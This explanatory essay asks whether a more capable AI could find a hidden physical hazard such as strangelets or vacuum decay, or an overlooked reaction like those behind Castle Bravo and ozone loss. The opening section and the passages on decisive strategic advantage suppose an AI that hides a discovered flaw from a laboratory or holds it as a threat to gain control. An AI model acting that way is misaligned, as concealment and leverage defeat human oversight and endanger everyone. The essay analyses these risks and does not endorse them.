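# Whether a more intelligent AI would find a catastrophic physical effect that humans had missed

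## What a hidden physical hazard is and how an AI could gain from finding one

A hidden physical hazard is an effect that could cause a global catastrophe but is unknown to the people able to trigger it. Physicists have looked for such effects before. In the 1940s some worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the air, and around 2000 others asked whether a particle collider could make a form of matter that would consume the Earth. Both times they worked through the physics and concluded that the experiment was safe. If AI systems become somewhat better at science than the best human experts, one of them might notice an effect that every human reviewer had missed, and might then be able to use it.

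Suppose a laboratory plans an experiment under conditions nobody has produced before. It asks a group of physicists for a safety review, a written scientific argument that the planned experiment cannot cause a catastrophe. The physicists find no danger, but an AI reads their review, notices that one step of the argument fails, and works out that the experiment would start a process nobody could stop. The AI could warn the laboratory, but it could also stay silent and let the experiment go ahead, or keep the knowledge to use as a threat.

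Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, a physicist's remark in print that it might create strangelets (hypothetical droplets of up, down and strange quarks) led to newspaper stories about disaster. The laboratory's director asked a team of physicists to investigate, and Scientific American reported their conclusion that any strangelet would exist only fleetingly and do no harm. Kent, an outside physicist, then reviewed the published arguments in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000). He found several ways in which the bounds drawn from observation could fail, some of them new, though the theoretical case for safety still stood. Kent published these gaps, but an AI that found a real one might not disclose it.

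Whether an effect is hidden depends on what people know, so the same effect can be hidden from one civilization and obvious to another. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium, each grain coated in a thin layer of inert oxide. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have rarely seen one. But a little oxygen and an intense spark would light the grains, and magnesium burns hot enough to break up the carbon dioxide and free more oxygen, so the fire would spread across the planet. The inhabitants would find this idea absurd until they had learned a good deal of chemistry, after which any of them could start the fire.

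### Runaway reactions and cross-sections

The magnesium fire is a runaway reaction, which releases energy and produces more of its own trigger than it uses up, so it spreads through the available fuel. A small cause can have planetary effects this way because the energy comes from fuel that is already there, and the experimenter supplies only the first trigger. The essay *(Don’t fear) the strangelet* gives the energy release and the surplus of triggers as the two conditions for a runaway. It adds that, in practice, the fuel must be stable enough not to decay before anyone can assemble the bomb.

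Uranium-235 meets all of these. Its half-life is 704 million years, so some of it has survived in the ground since the Earth formed. When a neutron strikes a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus can split into lighter, more tightly bound fragments, releasing energy and two or three neutrons. Some of these neutrons escape the metal, and others are absorbed by a nucleus without splitting it. The average number that go on to split another nucleus is called *k*. If *k* is 2, one fission leads to 2, then 4, then 8, and about eighty rounds of doubling are enough to use up a kilogram of uranium. If *k* is 0.9, one fission leads to an average total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 fissions, and the reaction dies out. Each fission releases the same energy in both cases, so whether the metal warms or explodes depends on whether *k* is below or above 1.

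A large store of energy is not enough to create a hazard. According to *(Don’t fear) the strangelet*, each joule used to heat the fuel in a thermonuclear weapon yields on the order of a hundred joules from fusion, but that energy dissipates too quickly to ignite the surrounding fuel. Designers get a larger explosion only by adding stages, each of which traps the energy from the previous one.

Whether *k* exceeds 1 depends heavily on cross-sections. A cross-section measures, in units of area, how likely two particles are to react when they meet. One can picture each nucleus as a disc facing the incoming particle, which reacts if it hits the disc and passes by if it misses. The disc's area represents only the likelihood of a reaction and need not match the real size of the nucleus. The fission cross-section of uranium-235 is several hundred times larger for slow neutrons than for fast neutrons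 coming straight from another fission.

In a material with *n* nuclei per unit of volume, each with cross-section σ, a particle travels an average of 1/(*n*σ) before it reacts. For fast neutrons in pure uranium-235 metal, *n* is about 4.9 × 10²² per cubic centimetre and σ is about 1.2 × 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres, so the average distance is roughly 17 centimetres. In a lump the size of a marble, nearly every neutron therefore escapes before it splits a nucleus, and *k* stays far below 1. In a big enough lump, enough neutrons split nuclei to push *k* above 1. The critical mass is the smallest amount of material in which this happens.

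The accuracy of such a calculation depends on the cross-sections used in it. In 1954 the designers of Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear test in the Pacific, expected a yield of 6 megatons. The bomb contained two isotopes of lithium, and they assumed that only lithium-6 would contribute, which in effect set the cross-section for making tritium from lithium-7 close to zero. Lithium-7 turned into tritium, a fusion fuel, far faster than they expected, and the yield was 15 megatons. *Which Future?* (Nielsen 2026) cites the test as a case where outstanding scientists failed to anticipate "a deadly possibility latent in nature". The test shows that a competent team can overlook a reaction in materials it chose itself, though it was not a hidden hazard in the sense used here, because it never threatened the whole world.

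### Bostrom's urn

The best-known general account of such dangers is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of gray. A black ball would be a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, because people can't tell a ball's color before they draw it or put it back afterward. Bostrom leaves open whether the urn contains a black ball.

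One relevant kind of black ball is a type-0 vulnerability, a technology with a hidden risk such that discovering the technology leads, by default, to the inadvertent devastation of civilization. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. The devastation is inadvertent if it comes from bad luck, meaning that the people in charge would have gone ahead even if they had all been cooperating, because they wrongly believed that the benefits outweighed the harms.

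The atomic bomb helps explain the restriction. Suppose careful work in the 1940s had shown a 1 per cent chance that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and that ten more years of study would have settled whether it would. The leaders of the Manhattan Project might have tested it anyway for fear that Germany would build one first. Rivalry as well as ignorance would then have been a cause of any disaster, so Bostrom would not count this as a clean type-0 case. A cleaner one is a physics experiment that unexpectedly starts turning ordinary matter into strange matter, though Bostrom, like the physicists, considers the chance of this negligible.

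Type-0 disasters are accidents in which everyone involved is equally ignorant, whereas in the laboratory story one party knows about the effect. That party could use it deliberately, which widens the range of effects worth worrying about. An accident requires an effect that people would run into while pursuing something else, but someone who wants a weapon can look for an arrangement of matter that no ordinary experiment, and perhaps no natural process, would ever produce. Nielsen's 2023 notes give the example of "Ice-9", an imaginary form of water that turns all other water into itself. Water molecules can arrange themselves in so many ways that billions of years of random jostling have tried only a minute share of them, so Ice-9 could be easy to make even if chance has never produced it. An adversary who understood water well would not search at random. Nielsen does not suggest that Ice-9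 is likely. The argument shows only that the absence of past accidents is weaker evidence that a deliberate search would fail than that another accident won't happen.

### Why a modest lead might be enough

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* introduced the term decisive strategic advantage for a lead that would let its holder take control of the world against all opposition. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, quote Bostrom's description of advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that the standard is relative, since a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The main obstacle now is nuclear retaliation. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that an AI would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation, and that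 a technology which spreads gradually through many economies would not necessarily give its leading developer such an advantage.

A small group could reach this position by ordinary means only with an enormous lead. In the discussion under KatjaGrace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one estimate was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that even this would leave the team with a modest fraction of total output. He thought the most realistic routes involved abrupt changes in how much different resources are worth, which might take a company from 0.01 per cent of the world's resources to 90 per cent.

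A new physical effect could cause a revaluation of that kind. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment, anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass. The actual Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars, according to Nielsen, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) puts it at 0.4 per cent of American GDP. Very little of this paid for energy as such, since Nielsen calculates that the electricity equivalent to a one-kiloton explosion would cost on the order of $50,000 at wholesale prices. Most of the difficulty lay in obtaining the fissile material, several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and nothing known beforehand guaranteed that the only route would be so hard. If an easier route had existed, knowing a single fact would have made a large industrial base unnecessary, and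 whoever learned it first would not have needed to be much cleverer than everyone else.

Cheaper attempts would also help an AI that is only modestly better than human physicists. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) estimates that developing one long-shot idea for a breakthrough costs perhaps a million dollars, and argues that AI could make this far cheaper. An AI system would then be worth running even if each attempt had only a tiny fraction of a good human team's chance of success. Even if the AI's best idea were only slightly better than a physicist's, the AI could investigate thousands of ideas that no physicist would have time for.

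Strategists already allow for such surprises. Hendrycks and colleagues end their list of possible AI-enabled superweapons with "unknown unknowns", and Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, warned a US Senate subcommittee that a "decisive wonder weapon" could suddenly emerge. Mitre's example was a cyberweapon, however, and most other candidates on such lists extend known technology. Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, gives some support for this focus, because he expects an early superintelligence to reach the technologies people already foresee before any they do not. He also reports the objection that a wonder weapon may require power, physical experiments and time as well as intelligence.

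An AI that could destroy the world could not necessarily rule it. An effect that consumed the whole planet would also consume the AI that used it, so it would be useful only as a threat, or if the AI did not care about its own survival. An effect whose reach the AI could control would be more useful, but is also much less likely to exist.

### Four links and three views

For an AI to gain from a hidden hazard, four things must hold:

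1. An effect of this kind exists, and somebody could trigger it with equipment within reach.
2. Human reviewers have missed it.
3. The AI finds it before they do.
4. The AI can use it to its advantage.

Each link is conditional on the ones before it, so the chance of the whole is a product:

The probability that an AI could gain from finding a hidden physical hazard is the product of four probabilities, each conditional on the ones before it: that the hazard exists, that reviewers missed it, that the AI finds it first, and that the AI can use it.

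A type-0 accident needs less. It is enough that the effect exists, that reviewers have missed it, and that somebody runs the experiment.

The conditions matter because what makes one link more likely can make another less likely. An AI without factories could use an effect that is easy to trigger, but nature or some past experiment has probably had the chance to trigger such an effect already, which counts against its existence. An effect that appears only in a huge, unusual machine could more easily have escaped notice, but the AI would need that machine to use it. The size of the AI's lead also matters, because an AI with a modest lead can find only what lies a little beyond the best human physics, and human physicists may soon find it themselves.

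There are three views on this question. The first is that a more capable mind would probably find such effects before people did, and that none of the four links is weak enough to dismiss. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that a deep understanding of reality can always be used for harm as well as good, and that superintelligence might rapidly uncover "recipes for ruin" that would otherwise have taken centuries to find. However, the argument assumes far more than a modest lead over humans, and its most developed example is an engineered virus.

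On the second view, the first step in the chain fails because known physics leaves no such effect within reach. *(Don't fear) the strangelet* examines the possible fuels one by one and finds no new runaway process that anyone could set off, with the potential exception of vacuum decay. Vacuum decay is a hypothetical change of empty space to a lower-energy state that would spread at almost the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

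The third view is that we can't be sure reviewers have missed nothing. A review that puts the danger at one in a billion may itself contain a mistake, and mistakes in scientific arguments are far more common than one in a billion. Bostrom says much the same of the strangelet case, where a hidden flaw in the analysis seems far more likely than a single instance of very bad luck. Someone who holds this view can remain undecided on whether an AI would find the flaw first, or could do anything with it.

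## The case that a more capable mind would find such effects first

The argument that an AI would find hidden hazards before humans usually starts from the history of science. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors, new materials and much of molecular biology, but also to nuclear weapons. In the 2025 essay, Nielsen doubts that anyone could have had the benefits without the weapons, because both came from the same understanding of matter. On this view, a mind that understands nature much better than people do will come across dangerous truths along with useful ones.

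The worst of these would be what Nielsen calls a recipe for ruin, a cheap technology that is easy to make and deploy and could end humanity or kill more than 90 per cent of it. Nielsen's claim about what nature might contain is stronger than Bostrom's, because Bostrom's black ball could be expensive and difficult to build. Nielsen acknowledges that nobody knows of such a recipe yet.

### Why better understanding might uncover dangers

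In biology, good and bad uses of knowledge are often closely linked. A researcher who learns what controls the spread of a virus, perhaps to make a gene therapy safer, has also learned how to make a virus spread faster. Nielsen concedes in a footnote to his 2026 essay that nuclear weapons don't fit this pattern. A chain reaction is a sudden change in how matter behaves, not the result of adjusting something useful in a harmful direction. For physics, he argues more generally that deeper understanding brings more control over matter, and that nothing guarantees this control will serve mostly good ends. He regards the balance of good and bad as an empirical question about our universe. This argument is much weaker than the biological one because it doesn't indicate how often a discovery in physics brings a new hazard.

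A cheap and easy act can cause immense destruction, though many people feel that it can't. Nielsen's counterexample is fire, which anyone can start for free. In 2014 the United States lost about $55 billion to fire and spent another $273 billion guarding against it. Expertise in a neighboring subject can mislead people too. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off, speaking "as an expert in explosives", but the explosives he knew were chemical. In his 2023 notes on Bostrom, Nielsen points out how absurd the Hiroshima bomb would sound to someone who had never heard of nuclear weapons. Two inert lumps of metal, each light enough for one person to carry, destroy a city if they come together fast enough.

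In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), Nielsen suggests that there may be a trivially easy way to end humanity that people are too stupid to find but a superintelligence could. In his 2026 essay, he adds that "a very slow-moving species" found all the threats we know about, and that an AI might find new ones ten or a hundred times faster.

Nielsen thinks it matters little who controls the AI. A perfectly obedient system would still give its owners the recipe if they asked, and somebody will always build a system that doesn't refuse. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who retrained an openly available model for only a few hundred dollars and made it far more helpful to anyone seeking pandemic agents. Nielsen would worry as much about an AI that announced its discovery as about the one in the laboratory story, which kept its discovery to itself.

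Even a hint that something is possible might be enough for others to work out how to do it. Ted Taylor, the leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that one way to make a bomb was so simple that he didn't want to describe it. After McPhee published the remark, at least two people worked out plausible designs. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built one, probably because fissile material is hard to get. But if knowing that an effect exists makes it much easier to find, an AI with a modest lead could lose it soon after revealing that it had found something.

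Nielsen has become more confident in Bostrom's hypothesis over time. In December 2023 he called it an open question, though he thought it unreasonable to be at all confident that it was false. By 2025 he thought it likely true, and in 2026 he called it "very likely" that superintelligence would find recipes for ruin. The later essays add mostly biological material, such as the example of mirror bacteria. These are hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of the normal ones, so immune systems might fail to recognize them. Some scientists working toward mirror life saw the danger themselves, published a warning in 2024 and gave up the work. If they were right, human experts found this hazard before anyone could trigger it.

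Nielsen's essays also contain a reason to doubt the conclusion. He argues that there are so many possible technologies that no civilization will ever find most of them, however much intelligence it applies. A recipe for ruin could be among those never found. He also describes a long email exchange with an acquaintance who considers such recipes extremely unlikely, and says that neither could prove the other wrong because existing evidence bears too little on the question.

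### How much might remain undiscovered

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, discusses Marie Curie in *Should We Ban Physics?* (2008). Radiation from the substances she isolated killed her, and she could not have known that it would. Yudkowsky writes that if the laws of physics had been different, purifying the same glowing material might have ignited the atmosphere. He imagines every possible universe, giving more weight to those with simpler laws, and considers two policies for an intelligent species. It could continue its experiments, or it could stop any that might create a new physical situation until it had made itself intelligent enough to reason without error. Yudkowsky doesn't say which policy would let more species survive, but he points out that a ban on physics would have prevented the Industrial Revolution.

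Simple laws can allow one arrangement of matter to set off an explosive change while similar arrangements do nothing. Uranium's critical mass, for example, follows from general rules about neutrons and nuclei, without a special law for that amount. One reader objected that simple laws would rarely allow a hidden danger of this kind, because they would need to single out the dangerous arrangement, which would make them more complicated. This objection is stronger against effects that would need a rule of their own.

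Another reader asked which conditions only intelligent beings can produce, and suggested refrigeration below 2.7 kelvin, the temperature of the radiation that fills space. Gas in the Boomerang Nebula cools naturally to about 1 kelvin, but laboratories now reach far lower temperatures. The reader thought it implausible that such cold would set off anything large.

Yudkowsky's novella *Three Worlds Collide* (2009) makes a different argument, that humans might not know of such an effect because its discoverers hid it. A starship's crew obtain an alien civilization's scientific archive, which lists a value for one physical constant ten orders of magnitude larger than the value in human textbooks. Human physicists had supposedly measured theirs with a machine the size of a small moon, so nobody could repeat the measurement at home. The ship's engineer tests the alien value and finds it correct,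 which means that any ship with a medium-sized engine can blow up a star. The physicists who discovered this had published a false value to keep others from finding out. One character asks what evidence people would see if physics did allow easily made superweapons, given that a responsible physicist who noticed one would hide it.

This weakens the inference that cheap superweapons are physically impossible because nobody has published one. Physicists have tried to hide such things. In 1939 Leo Szilard began urging colleagues to keep their results on fission out of the journals, and by 1940 most American physicists had agreed. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had stopped appearing and warned Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. The physicists in the story also had a secret that was easier to keep, because only one machine could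 measure the constant. Laboratories in several countries confirmed fission within weeks of Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann's report in January 1939 that uranium produced barium when struck by neutrons. An effect that any good laboratory can rediscover is unlikely to stay secret for long, so concealment can't explain decades of silence about an easy one.

In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025), Jordan Stone lists ten kinds of risk that might destroy a civilization spread across the galaxy, including strange matter, vacuum decay and hostile self-replicating machines. He says he wouldn't be so bold as to claim that a present-day PhD student like himself could name more than half of the risks on a superintelligent AI's list. He compares the task to asking an ancient Roman how AI might bring down a modern civilization. *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*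 (2026) restates the guess as at least half of the risks being undiscovered.

The only data behind this guess are, if anything, evidence against it. Stone listed 100 threats to the Earth from space, sorted them by decade of discovery, and found that the rate of discovery seemed to have passed its peak. He notes that an explosion in machine intelligence could raise the rate again, but says that any figure for this would be pure speculation. Many of the threats on his list may not be real. He gives strange matter a 20 per cent chance of being a genuine possibility, vacuum decay 50 per cent and time travel 10 per cent. A commenter on the 2025 post thought that most of the disasters either could be defended against or depended on shaky physics.

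Stone's guess also concerns what arbitrarily advanced technology could do. He suggests, for example, that triggering vacuum decay might take at least the energy of a star. An AI with a modest lead over human physicists would have far less energy than that, so even if half of all galactic risks are undiscovered, it might be unable to trigger any of the undiscovered ones on Earth.

### What experts have missed before

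Experts' past failures to foresee large physical effects provide firmer evidence. For example, the Castle Bravo nuclear test of March 1, 1954, yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6. The excess alone was about 600 times the Hiroshima explosion. Fallout reached inhabited islands and, according to Nielsen, seriously exposed more than a thousand people to radiation. Historians still dispute how many died.

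The usual explanation, which Nielsen repeats, is that the designers overlooked the tritium that lithium-7 would produce. The fuel was lithium deuteride, and according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo* only about 40 per cent of its lithium was lithium-6. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article on lawsuits to stop the Large Hadron Collider, gives the same explanation. It adds that a later test, Castle Romeo, reached 11 megatons, three times its predicted yield, and attributes the discrepancy to the same mistake.

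Physicists had neglected the lithium-7 reaction. A neutron with more than about 3 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy can break lithium-7 into a helium nucleus, a tritium nucleus and a slower neutron, which can then make more tritium from lithium-6. Nobody noticed this until sources of fast neutrons became common. Fusion of deuterium and tritium releases 14 MeV neutrons, and at that energy lithium-7 yields about ten times as much tritium as lithium-6. One of the first papers to measure the reaction came out on the day of the Bravo test. The cross-section it gave was about a seventh of the modern value, although it covered only one of the ways the reaction can happen. By July, Los Alamos had a figure close to today's, mostly from measurements that already existed.

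But this reaction did not cause the surprise, according to *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (Bates and Chadwick, 2024), a paper from Los Alamos. When the laboratory ran the Bravo design through its modern codes, lithium-7 added little to the yield. This contradicted the laboratory's own folklore, so Livermore, the other American weapons laboratory, was asked to check the result independently, and its codes gave a similar answer. Bates and Chadwick suspect some other flaw in the original calculations, perhaps in the equations for how the bomb's materials behave under extreme pressure. Few documents record how the designers explained the discrepancy at the time, and the cause may remain unknown. The modern calculations cover only Bravo, so they don't settle what happened with Romeo.

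Bravo is therefore poor evidence that one overlooked reaction can produce a disaster, though it is still good evidence that a first-rate team can be wrong by a factor of more than two about a device it designed. It is also a reason to be wary of how experts explain their mistakes afterward, since internal Los Alamos documents repeated the lithium-7 story, which went largely unchallenged for seventy years.

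Experts took much longer to notice the effect of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) on the ozone layer. Chemists at General Motors developed these compounds in 1928 as refrigerants that would neither burn nor poison anyone, and manufacturers began selling them in the early 1930s. CFCs are so stable that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys them. They drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks off chlorine atoms, and the chlorine attacks ozone in two steps:

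Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom emerges unchanged and can start again, so a single atom can destroy around 100,000 ozone molecules before another reaction removes it. James Lovelock, who first measured CFCs over the Atlantic, wrote in 1973 that they posed no conceivable hazard. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published their warning the next year, more than four decades after CFCs first went on sale.

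Even Molina and Rowland expected the whole ozone layer to thin gradually and did not predict the hole over Antarctica. In 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third. Scientists later traced the loss to reactions that earlier models had left out, which take place on cloud particles in the polar stratosphere. In 1987 governments agreed to limit CFCs under the Montreal Protocol. Without it, about two-thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065, according to a simulation by Newman and colleagues (2009).

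The ozone loss could have been much worse. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, pointed out in his Nobel lecture that bromine is almost a hundred times as dangerous to ozone as chlorine, atom for atom. If the chemical industry had developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs, he said, a catastrophic ozone hole would have opened everywhere and year-round during the 1970s, probably before atmospheric chemists knew enough to identify the cause. He concluded that humanity had been extremely lucky, since nobody before 1974 had thought about what either element would do to the atmosphere.

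Crutzen also helped discover nuclear winter. For decades after 1945, governments studied the blast, heat and fallout of nuclear weapons but largely ignored the smoke from burning cities. In 1982 the journal *Ambio* invited Crutzen and the chemist John Birks to write about the atmosphere after a nuclear war. They calculated that the fires would produce enough smoke to block much of the sunlight over the Northern Hemisphere. A year later, when the two superpowers already had tens of thousands of warheads, Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues modeled the resulting cooling and named it nuclear winter.

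No war has tested the prediction. Later models in the 1980s predicted milder cooling, and researchers still disagree about how much soot would rise high enough to stay in the air for years. At the severe end, Xia and colleagues (2022) estimated that famine after a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people. If that estimate is even roughly right, governments prepared for 37 years to use nuclear weapons without knowing about the effect that would kill the most people.

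### How far the record supports the view

Writers choose cases like these because they surprised people. Nobody has compiled a list of the new materials, machines and reactions that behaved more or less as expected. Nielsen accepts that it would be long, since he says that for every failure like asbestos or leaded gasoline there are thousands of innovations whose early problems existing institutions largely overcame. Without some count of the uneventful cases, we can't use three surprises to estimate how likely the next new experiment is to produce one.

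None of the three was a runaway reaction that could consume the planet. Castle Bravo's energy came from fuel its designers had put in the bomb. A nuclear winter would require hundreds or thousands of warheads to set cities on fire. The ozone reactions regenerate each chlorine atom but don't produce extra ones, so *k* cannot exceed 1 and the damage depends on how much CFC the factories release. In all three cases people had to supply the cause on an industrial scale, whereas the hazard in the laboratory story needs only a small trigger because its fuel is already in place. The ozone loss was also slow enough for governments to respond, and even Crutzen's bromine disaster would have built up over years of production.

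The record shows that experts can overlook a very large effect for decades. Lovelock had the measurements and the weapons laboratories had the computers, but almost nobody was working on the right questions. An AI that worked through thousands of neglected questions might do better, though it might need new experiments to answer them. In 1950, such an AI might have discovered the effect of CFCs on ozone more than twenty years before anyone else did. It is less clear what it could have done with that knowledge, because ozone loss is slow and would make a poor weapon.

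Defenders of the view argue that the absence of any planetary runaway so far doesn't, by itself, show that the danger is small. If an experiment had ever set one off, nobody would be left to record it. Every civilization that can look back over its history will therefore find no such disaster, whether the chance per experiment was one in a billion or one in ten.

This reply removes a piece of evidence against hidden hazards but is not evidence for them, since survivors would see the same disaster-free record if no such hazard existed. It also applies only to disasters that leave no witnesses. If nature contained many unknown runaway reactions, some would presumably be small enough for people to have survived and recorded them.

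Unforeseen runaway reactions have happened at the scale of a town. At a chemical plant in Oppau, Germany, workers used dynamite to loosen a caked mixture of ammonium sulfate and ammonium nitrate, which they believed could not explode. They had done this an estimated 20,000 times without trouble. On September 21, 1921, about a tenth of the 4,500 tonnes in the silo detonated, killing more than 500 people. The explosion was a runaway because the shock wave from each part of the mixture set off the next, and it stopped when it ran out of material that would detonate. No experiment is known to have set off an unforeseen runaway that destroyed a whole region, and a disaster of that size would have left plenty of survivors to report it.

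## The case that known physics leaves no such effect to find

Unlike the explosion at Oppau, a runaway that spread across the planet would need fuel everywhere, and physicists know very well what the Earth contains. *(Don't fear) the strangelet*, an essay by the LessWrong author djbinder, starts from this premise and argues that no such runaway remains to be found in new physics.

### An inventory of fuels

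The essay goes through everything that could serve as fuel and checks whether each one could meet both conditions for a runaway. A fuel can release energy only if it can turn into something more stable. Checking fuels works better than imagining disasters one by one because, if the list of fuels is complete, it also covers disasters that nobody has imagined. The judgments in this table are djbinder's.

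| Fuel | What it might become | Is the change possible? | Could it run away? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy nuclei | Lighter nuclei | Yes | Only in a few isotopes, such as uranium-235 |
| Light nuclei | Heavier nuclei | Yes | No, unless something confines the heat |
| Nuclei | Up-down quark matter | Very unlikely | No, because it would repel nuclei |
| Nuclei | Strange matter | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
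| Protons | Positrons | Probably | Very unlikely |
| Electrons, photons, neutrinos | Nothing lighter | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
| Dark matter | Light | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
| Small black holes | Larger black holes | Yes | Very unlikely |
| Empty space | A lower-energy vacuum | Probably | Yes, but probably nobody could start it on purpose |

Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, so a fission explosion can't spread into the ground. Light nuclei release energy when they fuse, but hot matter also loses energy as radiation. For nearly every fuel, the loss exceeds the gain at every temperature, which is why a bomb can't ignite the air. The exceptions are fuels based on deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Seawater contains deuterium but can't ignite, because it has only about one deuterium atom for every 6,700 hydrogen atoms and its oxygen makes it radiate energy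 far faster than fusion could supply it.

The electron is the lightest charged particle, and nature appears to conserve charge exactly, so an electron has nothing to decay into. The photon has no mass, so no particle is lighter. Some particle lighter than the neutrino might exist, but the neutrinos around us carry so little energy that people would barely notice if all of them turned into light.

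Dark matter, the unseen material whose gravity helps hold galaxies together, carries much more energy. If all the dark matter in our part of the galaxy became light, that light would heat the Earth like an oven at about 500 kelvin, or 230 °C. But a dark-matter chain reaction would have to release visible energy readily once it started, yet start so rarely that astronomers have never seen one. djbinder thinks it is extremely hard, perhaps impossible, to construct a theory that allows both. This row is still one of the less secure ones, because nobody knows what dark matter is.

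### Why strange matter might be more stable than iron

Strange matter would use ordinary nuclei as fuel, and it could exist without any new law of physics. Protons and neutrons consist of up and down quarks. Two identical quarks can't occupy the same state, so when many quarks crowd together, some have to take higher-energy states. Strange quarks, a third kind, have their own set of states, starting from the lowest. Turning some of the up and down quarks into strange quarks can therefore reduce the total energy, even though a strange quark is heavier.

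The physicists Arnold Bodmer, in 1971, and Edward Witten, in 1984, suggested that this energy saving might make strange matter the most stable form of matter. Strange matter would then need to have less energy per baryon (a particle of three quarks, such as a proton or neutron) than iron-56, which has about 930 MeV per baryon according to *Coexistence of strange quark stars and neutron stars* (2026).

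Even if strange matter is more stable than ordinary nuclei, changing a single quark in a nucleus into a strange quark raises the energy, which drops below its starting level only after many quarks have changed. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, point out that an iron-56 nucleus would need about 56 of these changes at once. Each depends on the weak nuclear force, which acts slowly, so iron essentially never turns into strange matter. Small droplets of strange matter are also less stable than large ones, because quarks near the surface add extra energy. *Strangelet Searches from Neutron Stars, Binary Mergers, and Gamma-Ray Bursts* (2025) puts the likely minimum for a stable strangelet at around 100 baryons.

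Physicists know the equations that would determine whether strange matter is stable, but can't solve them. Calculating the mass of one proton to within a few per cent took a supercomputer in 2008, and the computation required rises exponentially with the number of quarks. *Strange Matter* (2025) gives this complexity as the reason Witten's conjecture remains unproven. When Jaffe, Busza and colleagues reviewed RHIC's safety in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, they had to rely on simplified models. In these models, strange matter is stable only if one of the main parameters is lower than physicists usually favor, so the reviewers called stability unlikely but not impossible.

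Observations haven't settled the question either. Searches have produced no definitive evidence of strangelets, according to *Finding strangelets in cosmic rays from HESS J1731-347* (2025). Strangelets might still exist but form only rarely. Neutron stars are the most likely place for strange matter to form, and astrophysicists still discuss models in which some of these stars have converted to strange matter and others haven't.

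djbinder gives a 5 per cent chance that strange matter is more stable than ordinary nuclei, and another 5 per cent that matter made only of up and down quarks is. One chance in twenty would be alarming if stability were enough for a disaster, so the case for safety depends mostly on what a strangelet would do next.

### Why the charge decides whether a strangelet is dangerous

A strangelet has to touch a nucleus to convert it, and a positively charged strangelet would repel nuclei, which are also positive. The same repulsion keeps the hydrogen nuclei around us so far apart that they almost never fuse, even though fusion would release energy. Jaffe and colleagues worked out an example with 396 baryons, about as many as two colliding gold nuclei contain, and a charge of 6. At room temperature, it would fuse with hydrogen roughly once every 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ seconds. Each fusion would also tend to add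 charge to the strangelet, making the next one harder.

A neutral strangelet has no such barrier, and a negative one attracts nuclei. Jaffe and colleagues describe how a negative strangelet might grow. It would capture a nearby nucleus and absorb some of its protons and neutrons, which would release energy and leave the strangelet positive. If its most stable state is negative, it would then capture electrons until its charge was negative again, and attract another nucleus. Jaffe and colleagues knew of no absolute barrier to this growth, although it could stop if the strangelet reached a stable positive state or if the released energy broke it into unstable pieces.

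The charge of strange matter depends on its mix of quarks. An up quark has a charge of +2/3, while down and strange quarks each have −1/3, so equal numbers of all three have a total charge of zero. Because strange quarks are heavier, there should be slightly fewer of them, which makes the total positive. But the force between quarks is repulsive on average in this kind of matter, and less so for heavier quarks, which favors strange ones. If the force is strong enough, strange quarks outnumber the others and the charge becomes negative. A stronger repulsion also pushes the droplet apart, however, so the conditions that would make the charge negative also make strange matter less likely to be stable.

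Some models, however, allow strangelets to be negatively charged. *Properties of Exotic Matter for Heavy Ion Searches* calculated the masses of strangelets with up to 30 baryons and found that the long-lived ones had strongly negative charges, contrary to what most physicists believed. *Physics of Strange Matter* reports a similar result, and *Charge, strangeness and radius of strangelets* (2007) also lists negative charges as possible.

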